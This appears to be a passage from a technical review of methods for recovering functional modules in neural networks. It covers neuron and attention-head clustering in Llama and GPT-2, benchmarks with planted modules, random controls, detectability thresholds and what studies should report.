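Communities explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. They explained at least four layers together on 8.7% and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7% of the prompts. These explanations are partial because the attention heads and all the other layers kept working normally during the tests.

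The random baseline matters because the procedure gives each prompt many chances to succeed. In a separate run with one million prompts, the researchers swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which kept each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. Some probably passed because they contained one neuron that was nearly sufficient alone, like the layer-14 neuron for "an". So about seven percentage points of the coverage depend on which neurons the method grouped together.

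The same run compared different ways of selecting the top five neurons.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.7% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Standardised activation | 2.5% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.9% |

Selecting neurons by activation alone did no better than shuffling. This fits Lange and colleagues' finding that upstream and downstream measures produce different clusters, and it is evidence against using co-activation as a guide to what causes a prediction. The result may not apply to correlation-based clustering, because ranking neurons by activation on each prompt favours those that are always highly active, whereas a correlation matrix compares each neuron with its own average.

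Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 communities and found that most perform small tasks. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and 20% suppress particular tokens. One pair of neurons does little except make the word "fraction" less likely. Only 3% of the communities handle grammar, but they account for 15% of the prompts that the classified communities explain. Communities for retrieval and computation make up 4%, including a group of 42 neurons for multiplication. Without this group, the model completes "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47. Some labels may be wrong, and the researchers present them only as an illustration.

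### When a search finds nothing

About 90% of the prompts remain unexplained. Shilov and colleagues say that failing to find a community "does not establish that a behavior lacks a neuron-sparse mechanism". The prompts may include too few examples of the behavior, attribution may miss the relevant neurons, or the Leiden algorithm may put them in different groups. A neuron that serves two functions is also likely to be missing from one of its communities. Measuring only the last token excludes any mechanism that reads a number early in a sum and uses it later.

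The resolution had a large effect on the results. The best single setting explained 5.7% of prompts, and all six together explained 10.3%. Adding eight more settings raised this only to 10.4%, so a finer search over resolutions is unlikely to reveal much more. The results were also sensitive to the prompts used to build the graph. The kind of prompt may matter more than the number, since the run with one million prompts reached nearly the same coverage as the run with ten million, although the two used somewhat different test sets.

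*No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) examines neurons in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models that have an unusually strong influence on predictions of rare tokens. Graph-based clustering showed that these neurons were spread out rather than grouped together, as a module might be. Disabling attention heads produced no evidence that attention directs rare tokens to them. The paper concludes that the specialisation is distributed rather than modular.

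The search may have found no module because none exists, but clustering also has difficulty detecting neurons that work together only on rare tokens, because they are seldom active together. The negative result would be stronger evidence against a module if the same search had recovered an artificial group of similar size and strength planted in the same data.

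## How can recovery be tested on networks whose modules are known?

Researchers can test a recovery method by planting modules in a data set or a network, hiding the labels, and comparing the groups the method returns with the planted ones. More realistic tests have less certain labels. Simulated modules have certain labels but may look nothing like the ones that training produces, and nobody knows for sure what the modules in an ordinary trained network are.

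### Simulated graphs and activations

The most artificial test draws a graph from the stochastic block model. Theory gives the detectability threshold for this model, so a tester can tell whether a method failed because it is bad or because the task is impossible. With four groups and 16 links per node, the threshold is 7 links inside the node's own group, so a method that needs 10 is not using all the available information.

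The planted partition has equal groups and nearly equal degrees, which few real networks have. The LFR benchmark, which Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi introduced in 2008, draws both the degrees and the group sizes from power laws, so that a few are large and most are small. A mixing parameter $\mu$ sets the fraction of each node's links that leave its group. Experimenters raise $\mu$ step by step and plot how well each method does. If the groups and degrees were equal, the Kesten-Stigum threshold would correspond to

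$$\mu = \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\right),$$

which is 0.56 for four groups at a mean degree of $c = 16$, and close to 0.75 for a large number of groups. This formula does not hold for the unequal groups of an LFR graph, where small groups can vanish at a different $\mu$ from large ones. LFR graphs are therefore better for ranking methods than for measuring how close a method comes to the theoretical limit.

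Neither kind of graph contains the extra triangles that correlations create, so a method could do well on both and still find false modules in a co-activation matrix. Simulating activations from the factor model avoids this problem because it tests the whole pipeline, including the choice of similarity measure and any cut-off.

A tester can go one step further and plant a module in recordings from a real network. The tester scales every unit's activation $x_i(t)$ to mean 0 and variance 1, picks $m$ units at random, and replaces their activations with

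$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\; x_i(t) + \sqrt{\rho}\; z(t),$$

where $z(t)$ is a new random signal that all $m$ units share. The network's own correlations stay in the data, along with their structural noise. For SAE features, which rarely fire, the tester can move some of the firings of the chosen features onto the same tokens. The search for a module of rare-token neurons in GPT-2 XL lacked a check of this kind.

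A signal planted in recorded activations has no effect on the network's output, so this test cannot evaluate methods based on attribution. Testing those methods requires a network that uses its modules to compute its output.

### Transformers with a known circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of every component is known. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. Most of the compiled weights and the resulting activations are zero, and no two features overlap in the same neurons. Such a network would contain almost no noise to interfere with a clustering method.

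InterpBench is an attempt by Gupta and colleagues to provide more realistic test networks. It contains 86 small transformers. 85 of them implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues trained each network by gradient descent to match a known program step by step. During training, they ran the network on one input but replaced one component's activations with those from a second input. If the component is supposed to hold a count, for example, this swap should change the network's output exactly as changing the count would change the program's output. The training penalised any difference.

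Even with that penalty, components with no assigned role can still help to compute the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped the activations of those components too, and penalised any change in the output. They trained their models with both penalties until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation input. Without the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

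There is still some doubt about the labels. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' activations with their averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they set activations to zero, some components outside it mattered too. Many researchers consider zeroing activations unreliable because it can push a network into states it never normally reaches.

They used 16 of the models to compare five circuit discovery methods, which look for the connections that a given behavior depends on. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

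The gradients in the InterpBench models were very small, possibly because the models were trained to perfect scores, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this made gradient-based methods perform worse. The attribution score that Shilov and colleagues used to build their graph of Llama neurons also relies on gradients, so it might do worse on InterpBench than on an ordinary model.

A more basic limitation of the benchmark for clustering is that each network implements a single algorithm, so it has only one module. A test of clustering needs several circuits in one network, which Gupta and colleagues list as future work. The benchmark's labels also apply to whole attention heads and feedforward layers instead of neurons.

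### Networks trained on tasks with known parts

It is much easier to train an ordinary network on a task that has separate parts and to assume that the network has a module for each. Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, found that this assumption is unsafe. In one of their tasks, two of the four outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the other two outputs only on the last two inputs. They measured the strength of the connection from each input to each output by multiplying the sizes of the weights along every path and adding up the results. In networks with one hidden layer, the paths that crossed between the two halves of the task were significantly weaker. With two or three hidden layers they were not, although these networks also solved the task perfectly. (The measure ignores the signs of the weights, so it counts paths that cancel each other out.)

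Patil and colleagues then removed neurons, and after that connections, until removing any more would have reduced accuracy. This separated the modules, and 33 of 36 pruned networks that had learned to read two handwritten digits side by side consisted of two completely disconnected parts. In other tasks, the input modules were detected less often as two sub-functions shared more of their inputs. Networks with too few layers merged stages of the computation that deeper networks kept separate. A clustering method may therefore score badly on an unpruned network because the network doesn't contain the expected modules.

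Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, built a benchmark from multi-step functions, with the steps joined in a graph that is hidden from the network during training. They designed a network in which every neuron has a learned position and connects only to nearby neurons in the next layer. After training, they clustered the neurons by position and compared the links between clusters with the links in the hidden graph. They scored the match by F1, which is high only if most of the true links appear and most of the reported links are true. The average F1 over four kinds of graph was more than three times as high in the trained networks as in untrained or randomised ones.

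Zhou and colleagues used the true values of the intermediate steps to match clusters to steps, so the recovery was not blind. They also note that several graphs can compute the same function, so a network may solve the task using a different graph from the hidden one. They treat the hidden graph as a reference for comparison and do not require the network to reproduce it.

### Agents that learn a module for each direction

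In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small reinforcement learning agents in a way that made modules appear. The agents had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and moved around a grid to reach a goal. Each neuron had a position, and training penalised longer connections more. Training also periodically swapped neurons' positions to shorten important connections. As the penalty grew, the networks separated into modules for moving along different axes.

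They clustered each network by its weights, using four versions of the Louvain algorithm, and separately by the correlations between activations. The table gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two groupings, averaged over ten runs in each of three games.

| Penalty | Standard Louvain | Input layer assigned last | With merging | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
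| 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

These figures measure agreement between two clusterings rather than recovery, and both clusterings could be wrong in the same way. The last two columns are also inflated, because the merging step joins neighbouring modules whenever that raises the sum of two quantities, one of which is this same ARI. The first two columns do not have this problem and still rise with the penalty, so the weights and the activations do agree more as the modules separate.

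Sharing an input between modules made standard Louvain much worse. In one game, the agent has to go to the correct one of two keys, and the modules for both axes depend on which key is correct. Standard Louvain's ARI stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 at every penalty in this game.

Soligo and colleagues got better evidence for the modules by disabling them. Overwriting one module's weights in a three-dimensional game cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In the key game, another module accounted for 95% of up and down moves. In a key-game network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other cut moves along its own axis by only 42%.

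The penalty is useful for a recovery test because adjusting it changes the strength of the modules. At the highest penalties, the modules in two of the games lose all connection to each other, so even a method that only lists the connected pieces would succeed. Intermediate penalties are more informative. By the time the penalty produced modules, the agents' success rate had fallen by 11–13% in two of the games, though by under 1% in the key game.

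### Backups, partners and standbys

In the networks so far, a unit either belongs to a module or does not. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a system in which units also depend on each other in different ways. It has 24 units:

- three critical units, each of which matters on its own;
- three redundant pairs, which keep working if either member survives;
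- three complementary pairs, which work only if both members do;
- two pairs in which a standby unit can replace the active one;
- five units that contribute little or nothing.

Removing units one at a time cannot distinguish these roles. Let $C$ be the size of the change in the output, and compare the effect of removing two units together with the sum of their separate effects:

$$J = C(\text{both}) - C(\text{first}) - C(\text{second}).$$

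$J$ is positive for a redundant pair because removing either unit alone has no effect. It is negative for a complementary pair because removing one unit already destroys the function, so removing the other has no further effect.

A program that was not given the units' roles removed each unit once, tested 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and tried eight replacements. It then ranked all the pairs by how likely they were to be redundant or complementary. Over 20 versions of the system, the average precision was 0.54 for redundant pairs, where guessing would give 3/276, or 0.011. It was 0.75 for standby pairs. For complementary pairs it was 0.016, barely better than guessing, and the program got the sign of $J$ right for only 18% of them.

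Tomaszewski used interventions throughout and did not cluster activations, so these results don't measure how well co-activation methods perform. The system would still be a good test for them, because two complementary units need not be active on the same inputs, so a method that groups units by correlation could miss the pair.

### Heads that share keys and values

All of these networks are small or specially trained, but some large language models have groups that are known with certainty from their architecture, without anyone planting them. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To save memory, each group of four heads shares the weights for its "keys" and "values", which determine what a head can look for and what it can copy. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether clustering could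 find these groups from activity alone.

The researchers ran the model on about 50,000 tokens of varied text and recorded the size of each head's output at every token. All the heads in a layer read the same input, which makes their activity rise and fall together. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the part of each signal that followed the size of the input. They then correlated the remainders for all 1,024 heads, set negative correlations to zero, and ran Louvain.

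Heads in the same group had an average correlation of 0.36 in absolute value, compared with 0.18 for heads in the same layer but different groups. The clusters' purity, here the average fraction of a group's heads that fall in the same cluster, was 0.795. When the researchers shuffled the group labels within each layer 10,000 times, purity averaged 0.685 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The clusters scored about 16 standard deviations above that average, which is too far to be explained by chance.

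It is also far from recovering the groups. Purity is 1 if a method puts every head in one cluster, so larger clusters tend to score higher. Li and colleagues tried 16 resolutions and kept the division with the highest modularity, but the modularity of any division falls as the resolution parameter rises, so this rule favours the lowest resolution and the largest clusters. The shuffled score suggests how large the clusters were, since purity would be about 0.68 if each layer's heads fell at random into two equal clusters. The result therefore looks like a coarse division that tends not to split the groups. Dividing every layer into two clusters of 16 heads without splitting any group would give a purity of 1 but an ARI of only 0.33.

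The choice of null models is the most reusable part of the study. There are four:

- Scrambling the timing of each head's activity while keeping its rhythm tests whether the correlations between heads are real.
- Rewiring the correlation graph while keeping the number of links at each head tests whether its modularity is unusually high.
- Shuffling the heads within each layer tests the links that the researchers calculated from the weights.
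- Shuffling known labels while leaving the clusters alone tests whether the two agree by more than chance.

Shuffling within layers matters here because heads in the same layer have correlated activity for reasons unrelated to their group. If the shuffle had been across the whole model, the method would have scored well just for finding layers.

The test cannot show that clustering finds functions, because four heads that share weights respond to similar things by design but may perform quite different functions.

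### Why human labels are not ground truth

The same researchers also tried to recover a circuit with a known function in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary", and had sorted them into seven classes by what each head contributes. The table compares the clusters with these classes. The ranges cover two ways of measuring correlation.

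| | Purity | NMI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.81–0.85 | 0.37–0.41 |
| Trained network, class labels shuffled | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The clusters are clearly related to the classes. Depth may explain part of the match, because the classes sit in different layers (the heads that detect repeated names come early, and those that write the answer come late) and heads in the same layer tend to be correlated. The shuffle here ignored layers, unlike the one for Llama. The random network partly answers this objection, because it has the same layers and its clusters hardly matched the classes.

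A mismatch would have been harder to interpret, because a method that disagreed with the seven classes could still be right. Gupta and colleagues point out that circuits found by hand, such as this one, do not fully reproduce the model's behavior, so they may not be the circuits the model uses.

The problem is worse for labels that describe the data instead of the network, such as the classes of images or the topics of documents. Peel, Larremore and Clauset list four reasons why a clustering might fail to match such metadata: the metadata may be irrelevant to the network's structure, the two may reflect different aspects of it, the network may have no groups, or the method may be poor. Only the last is a fault in the method, and the score can't be used to tell which reason applies. Hod and colleagues' clusters did not match the classes that their image classifiers recognised, possibly because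 the classifiers had no separate module for each class. Labels that a language model writes for a cluster also describe when its units are active and give little information about what the units do.

Agreement with human labels is some evidence that a method works, since a useless method would be unlikely to achieve it. But a tester who picks the method that agrees best will end up with one that reproduces what people already expected.

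### Controls with random parts

A method should also face data in which there is nothing to find. Three controls are useful, and they rule out different things.

| Control | What it removes | Where remaining "modules" could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each unit's activations over inputs | All relations between units | Chance correlations or the clustering method |
| Use a network with random weights | Everything the network learned | The input data or the architecture |
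| Use an SAE with random directions on the real network | The learned dictionary | Anything except the dictionary |

Li and colleagues randomised the weights by drawing new ones, while Filan and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes. Shuffling is the stricter control, because training changes the sizes of the weights as well as their arrangement.

Random dictionaries matter because SAE features can look meaningful without being features of the model. Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of them. Three others explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these matched only three. When some features were much rarer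 than others, as in real models, the best design recovered 43%, and all four designs found almost only the most common features. An SAE could therefore miss a module made of rare features before clustering begins.

The tests on real models compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. In the first, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder, which determines when each feature fires.

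The second version did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs, explaining 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and scoring 0.88 for the interpretability of its features, compared with 0.90. But its directions were only partly random, because training can still freely set the component that makes up 36% of a direction's squared length when its cosine to its starting point is 0.8. The SAEs with completely fixed directions did less well, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary ones. Learning the directions evidently helps, though SAEs can achieve a good deal of each score without it.

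Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data that would make a good control for feature clustering, though they did not cluster features themselves. The features in this data switch on independently, so any module that a pipeline finds is false.

### A test protocol

The steps below combine the useful parts of these studies. The running example is a factor model with $N = 1{,}024$ units in $K = 16$ equal modules, recorded on $T = 4{,}096$ independent inputs.

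1. Plant the modules, and confirm that they are there. In a simulation this needs no effort. In a trained network, disable each module and check that it affects its own part of the task and little else. Tomaszewski checked every version of the system in this way before testing anything on it.

2. Predict the result before running the method. For correlation data, the BBP condition puts the threshold in the example at a correlation of $\rho = 0.0078$. Theory also predicts what happens above it. If the signal is $s$ times the threshold value of $m\rho/(1-\rho)$, the squared cosine between a module's true pattern and the leading eigenvectors should be

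$$\frac{1 - 1/s^2}{1 + \sqrt{N/T}\,/s}.$$

| Signal relative to threshold | Correlation inside modules | Predicted squared cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0078 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.0097 | 0.26 |
| 1.5 | 0.0116 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.0154 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.0229 | 0.76 |

3. Sweep the signal across the threshold, and repeat the sweep for different values of $T$ and $K$. With four times as many inputs, recovery should begin at half the correlation. With 64 modules instead of 16, it should begin at about four times the correlation. If the starting point stops moving as $T$ grows, the remaining limit is structural noise or a fault in the method.

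4. Vary the overlap separately. Let a growing fraction of units carry the signals of two modules. Patil and colleagues' results suggest that performance will fall well before the overlap is complete.

5. Repeat everything at several sizes, keeping $K$ and the ratio $N/T$ fixed. At a true phase transition, the rise from zero becomes steeper as the network grows. For the eigenvalues, the width of the transition shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/3}$, so eight times as many units should halve it. A decline that stays equally gradual at every size has some other cause.

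6. Score by ARI. For equal groups, random guessing gives an ARI with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}/N$, or 0.0014 in the example, so even a score of 0.01 is well above chance. ARI needs one label per unit. For units in two modules, report instead how much of each module its best-matching group contains, and how much of that group belongs to the module.

7. When the method fails above the threshold, calculate its own score for the true division. If the true division scores higher than the one the method returned, the search got stuck, and more restarts or a better algorithm may help. If it scores lower, the method is maximising the wrong thing and a better search will not fix it.

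8. Keep the labels from whoever tunes the method. One person plants the modules, shuffles the names of the units, and mixes in some data sets with no modules. Another chooses the settings, including $K$ if the method needs it, on practice data. The settings then stay fixed for a fresh set of networks. Tomaszewski went further and did not carry out the interventions used for scoring until the program had committed itself to its predictions.

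9. Run the three controls with exactly the same settings, and report how many modules the method finds in each. If it finds as many with random weights as with trained ones, its modules in the trained network are not evidence of anything learned.

10. Plant modules of several sizes and strengths in recordings from the network of interest, and record the weakest that the method finds reliably. If it finds planted groups of 100 neurons down to a correlation of 0.02, say, then a failure to find a real module rules out one of that size and strength that behaves like the planted ones. It does not rule out a weaker module, or one whose members are never active together.

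## Where do real networks stand relative to the thresholds?

Two published searches give enough detail for an estimate, and in both, sampling noise is too small to be the main obstacle. In the graph of Llama neurons built at Goodfire, the method's cut-offs and the mix of prompts matter more than the number of prompts. Among Llama's attention heads, shared input creates correlations that obscure the groups, and recording more tokens would not remove those correlations. These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Unless stated otherwise, they assume equal modules, equally active units and independent inputs, none of which holds in real networks.

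No published study appears to place the functional modules of a trained network against a detectability threshold. The nearest match is *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), a study of weight updates during training. The signals in those updates were at least 20 times stronger than the BBP threshold, the level at which a signal's eigenvalue leaves the noise band, so the threshold had no practical effect. According to the paper, it would probably matter in much smaller layers or noisier training.

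Other studies also compare a language model's activations with the noise band. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a large noisy bulk of eigenvalues with a few outliers, and *EigenTrack* (2025) uses the band as a reference for detecting hallucinations. An outlier is not necessarily a module, because random weights alone can push eigenvalues out of the band.

The threshold formula depends on whether it refers to the signal alone or to the signal and noise together. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) defines $\theta$ as the strength a signal adds to noise of variance 1 and gives the condition as $\theta > 1 + \sqrt{q}$, where $q = N/T$, but that condition applies to the signal and noise together. For $\theta$ alone, the condition is $\theta > \sqrt{q}$, as in *A Federated Many-to-One Hopfield model for associative Neural Networks* (2026). Applying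 the first condition to $\theta$ in the neuron graph below, where $q = 0.043$, would raise the threshold almost sixfold.

### Ten million prompts and 430,080 neurons

In the graph that Shilov and colleagues built, an average neuron made its layer's top five on about 3,490 prompts. Two unrelated average neurons would share about 1.2 such prompts by chance. A link required a z-score of at least 8, or about ten shared prompts, which is eight times the chance rate.

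If chance overlaps follow a Poisson distribution, only about 6,600 of the 92 billion pairs would pass this cut by luck, or one false link for every 65 neurons, so the graph would contain almost no sampling noise.

At one resolution, 5,281 communities explained at least ten prompts each. Suppose that all the neurons belonged to that many equal modules, with 81 neurons in each. The number of modules would be well above $\sqrt{N}$, which is 656, so the theory for many groups applies more closely. But Carpentier and colleagues add that if the graph is sparse enough, the Kesten-Stigum threshold applies even with this many groups. With hardly any false links, that threshold reduces to each neuron having slightly more than one link inside its module, which is the point where links start to join the module's members into one connected piece.

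To reach that point, pairs of neurons in an 81-neuron module must be active together about four times as often as expected by chance. Only about one pair in 80 then passes the cut, but each neuron has 80 possible partners, so on average about one of them passes. In a ten-neuron module, pairs must be active together about six times as often as expected by chance.

Spectral clustering of the full table of counts would need a factor of 8.3. But *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, for a similar threshold, that some estimators may still succeed below it. For methods that compare individual pairs, the theory for correlation data gives a limit near 1.9 times the chance rate, though the logarithmic factors it omits could raise that to about four times. So the cut at 8 probably does little harm.

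### Links that come from the subject matter

The graph also links some neurons because they are active on the same kind of text, even though they don't share a function. A quarter of the main prompt mix came from a collection of mathematical web pages. Two average neurons that make the top five only on those pages, but are otherwise unrelated, coincide about 4.9 times, which is four times the chance rate. About 1.1% of such pairs pass the cut. If there were 10,000 such neurons, each would have more than a hundred links to the others, compared with 0.03 from sampling noise.

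The next table shows how such links raise the threshold. It uses the formulas of Carpentier and colleagues without their unknown logarithmic factors.

| Links per neuron to other modules | Extra links needed inside: Kesten-Stigum | Many-groups formula, modules of 81 | Many-groups formula, modules of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
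| 1,000 | 32 | 13 | 4.2 |

For modules of 81 neurons, the two theories differ by less than a factor of three, and the missing logarithmic factors could easily be larger than that. For modules of ten, the theories differ on whether recovery is possible. A neuron in such a module can link to only nine others inside it, so with 100 outside links it could never meet the Kesten-Stigum condition, but three inside links might be enough for a method that searches for small, tightly linked sets. Small modules matter for Llama because Shilov and colleagues found that its communities most often had fewer than ten neurons.

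The formulas assume that outside links are scattered at random, but links between mathematical neurons would form a large group, which a clustering method might report as a module. About 9% of the communities that a language model classified promote the vocabulary of one topic. These communities passed causal tests, so they affect predictions, but some of their neurons may be grouped together only because they share a topic.

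### Which limit binds for the neurons

The clustering step required much more than any of these thresholds. At the lowest of the six main resolutions, a community needed an average z-score of 32 per pair, so two average neurons would have to appear together on about 36 prompts, or 30 times the chance rate. At a resolution of 256, the most productive setting, they would have to appear together on about 280 prompts, or 8% of the prompts on which each one appears.

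A module could therefore be detectable in principle but too weak to find at these settings. There are probably few such modules. Shilov and colleagues also tried resolutions down to 0.25, at which a community needs only about 3% of its pairs to be linked at the minimum z-score, and these extra settings barely increased the share of prompts explained. This evidence is incomplete because low resolutions produce large communities, and the researchers discarded those with more than 128 neurons, along with any weak modules inside them.

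The number of prompts does not seem to be the main limit either, since a run with a tenth as many prompts explained nearly the same share. For neurons of average frequency, the more likely obstacles are the steps before clustering, such as scoring neurons only at the last token, and links that come from the subject matter.

### Rare neurons and small modules

Neurons differ widely in how often they make the top five, so the same z-score cutoff sets a different requirement for each of them. Shilov and colleagues also required at least five shared prompts. The requirements for two neurons with the same frequency are as follows.

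| Prompts on which each neuron appears | Shared by chance | Shared prompts needed for a link | Multiple of the chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 349 | 0.012 | 5 | 410 |
| 3,490 | 1.2 | 10 | 8 |
| 34,900 | 122 | 210 | 1.7 |
| 349,000 | 12,200 | 13,000 | 1.07 |

For common neurons, almost any shared subject matter produces a link. Two neurons on the third row that appeared only on mathematical pages would appear together at four times the chance rate and easily pass the threshold. For rare neurons, the amount of data is the limit. With ten times as many prompts, the multiple on the first row would fall from 410 to 41. A larger sample would therefore mostly help find modules for rare behaviors, but would add little to the share of prompts explained.

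Uneven module sizes mean that there is no single threshold. Li and Peel (2026), in *Detectability of minority communities in networks*, worked out what happens when a block model has a few large groups and a few small ones. For spectral clustering, two small groups of $m$ nodes each can be told apart only if

$$m\,(p_{in} - p_{out}) > \sqrt{c},$$

where $c$ is approximately the mean degree. A group half the size therefore needs twice the surplus density.

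Below that point, recovery of the small groups fails in stages. Li and Peel simulated graphs of 6,000 nodes with two large and two small groups and a mean degree of about 5. When the small groups had 750 nodes each, spectral clustering spread their members over the two large groups. At 1,170 nodes each, it found the small groups but merged them into one, and at 1,320 it separated all four groups. Belief propagation did better on small groups. In the first two cases the graph as a whole is above the Kesten-Stigum threshold, so an overall signal strength above the threshold doesn't guarantee that every module can be recovered.

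The theory covers a small, fixed number of groups. In a graph with thousands of modules, methods that compare pairs directly may find some modules that this condition rules out. The theory still explains why an estimate based on 5,281 equal-sized modules could be too optimistic for the smallest ones.

### Attention heads and 49,152 tokens

The second case is the test on Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads, which share some weights in groups of four. Li and colleagues recorded 24 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 49,152 tokens in all. If the tokens were independent, the measured correlation between two unrelated heads would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0045 and an average magnitude of 0.0036. For pairs of heads in the same layer but different groups, the average magnitude was 0.176, about 50 times as large. Sampling noise would be that large only if the sample were as small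 as about 20 independent tokens.

Tokens in a text are far from independent. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a layer's activations are at two positions in a text. In Gemma 2 9B, this similarity faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers, where SAE features also stayed active for longer. The same text therefore probably contains fewer effectively independent inputs for a late layer than for an early one.

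*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the activations at the next token. Some of this is automatic, since 500 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would capture about 12% of the variance. The paper also found that the autocorrelation changes with position in the text, so even using a separate effective sample size for each layer is a simplification.

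This dependence could not reduce 49,152 tokens to 20. If the autocorrelation of every head's activity fell only inversely with the fourth root of distance, it would still be 0.15 at the far end of a sequence. By the formula for effective inputs, the recording would then be equivalent to about 270 independent tokens, and noise would produce an average magnitude of 0.05. Even if every head kept one fixed value throughout each sequence, there would be 24 independent inputs and an average of 0.16. This is still slightly below the observed figure, and real heads vary far more within a sequence.

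Most of the correlation must therefore come from shared input or from the network's structure. Li and colleagues corrected for shared input, but their formula removes only the part of the correlation that varies with the size of the vector at layer 0, before any layer has added to it. Heads in layer 20 also share everything the first 20 layers added, and the formula doesn't remove any correlation this causes.

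A few extreme tokens could have a similar effect. If every head's output at the first token of each sequence were 20 standard deviations above its usual level, those 24 tokens alone would give every pair of heads a correlation of about 0.16. Recording more sequences would not lower this correlation, because each would add another extreme first token.

### Which limit binds for the heads

If sampling noise were the only noise, groups of four among 1,024 heads would produce eigenvalues outside the noise band once the correlation within groups reached 0.035. The measured average correlation within groups was 0.360, about ten times higher, but the clusters only roughly matched the groups.

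The background correlations can explain why. If we treat them as random, with the same spread that 20 independent inputs would give, the BBP condition requires a correlation of about 0.24 when each layer is clustered separately. It requires about 0.64 when all 1,024 heads are clustered together and the background is as strong between layers as within them. The measured correlation, 0.360, lies between the two. The background is probably weaker between layers, so the true requirement for the whole model should be below 0.64.

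The same difficulty shows up for a single head. Its layer contains three partners in its group and 28 heads outside the group. If the background correlations follow a normal distribution, about three of those 28 will have a correlation with it above 0.36 in magnitude, as many as it has partners.

Recovery therefore seems to be limited here by the structure of the correlations rather than by sampling noise. The calculation is rough, since 32 heads are too few for a theory of large matrices and the published averages ignore the signs of the correlations. It is easy to test, because with four times as many tokens the background of 0.176 should hardly change, whereas sampling noise would halve. Clustering each layer separately, with a better correction for shared input, would be more likely to reveal the groups than recording more tokens.

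### What a study should report

Estimates of this kind can be impossible when a paper leaves out small details, such as how often features fire. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin ran a million tokens of text through Gemma 3 and built co-activation networks of 16,384 features per layer. Suppose a layer contained 100 equal modules. If each feature fired on one token in 1,000, features in the same module would have to fire together 1.8 times as often as chance for spectral clustering to find the module. If each fired on one token in 10,000, they would have to fire together 8.8 times as often as chance, or about 26 times if the effective sample were also only 100,000 tokens.

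The following quantities would let other researchers make the estimate:

- **Units.** The number recorded, and how many remain after each filter.
- **Inputs.** The number of tokens, how many come from each document, the mix of sources, and the autocorrelation of activity in each layer.
- **Firing rates.** The whole distribution, because an average says little about rare units.
- **Links.** The similarity measure, every cut-off, and the number of links that would pass by chance.
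- **The graph.** The mean and variance of both the number of links per unit and the link weights. The threshold that Radicchi and colleagues derived for weighted graphs depends on exactly these.
- **Groups.** Their number and sizes at each resolution.
- **Correlations.** Their mean and spread inside and between groups, with signs, measured on inputs that played no part in the clustering.
- **A smaller sample.** The same correlations from a quarter of the inputs. If the spread between groups doubles, it is mostly sampling noise, and if it stays the same, it is mostly structure.

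*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, a study of single-cell models, gives these details briefly in its methods section: the number of positions (4,056,351), the number of active features at each (32), the test for a link ($p < 0.001$ against shuffled data) and the Leiden resolution (1.0). From the test alone, a reader can work out that a dictionary of 4,000 features would have about four false links per feature, over a hundred times as many as in the Llama graph.

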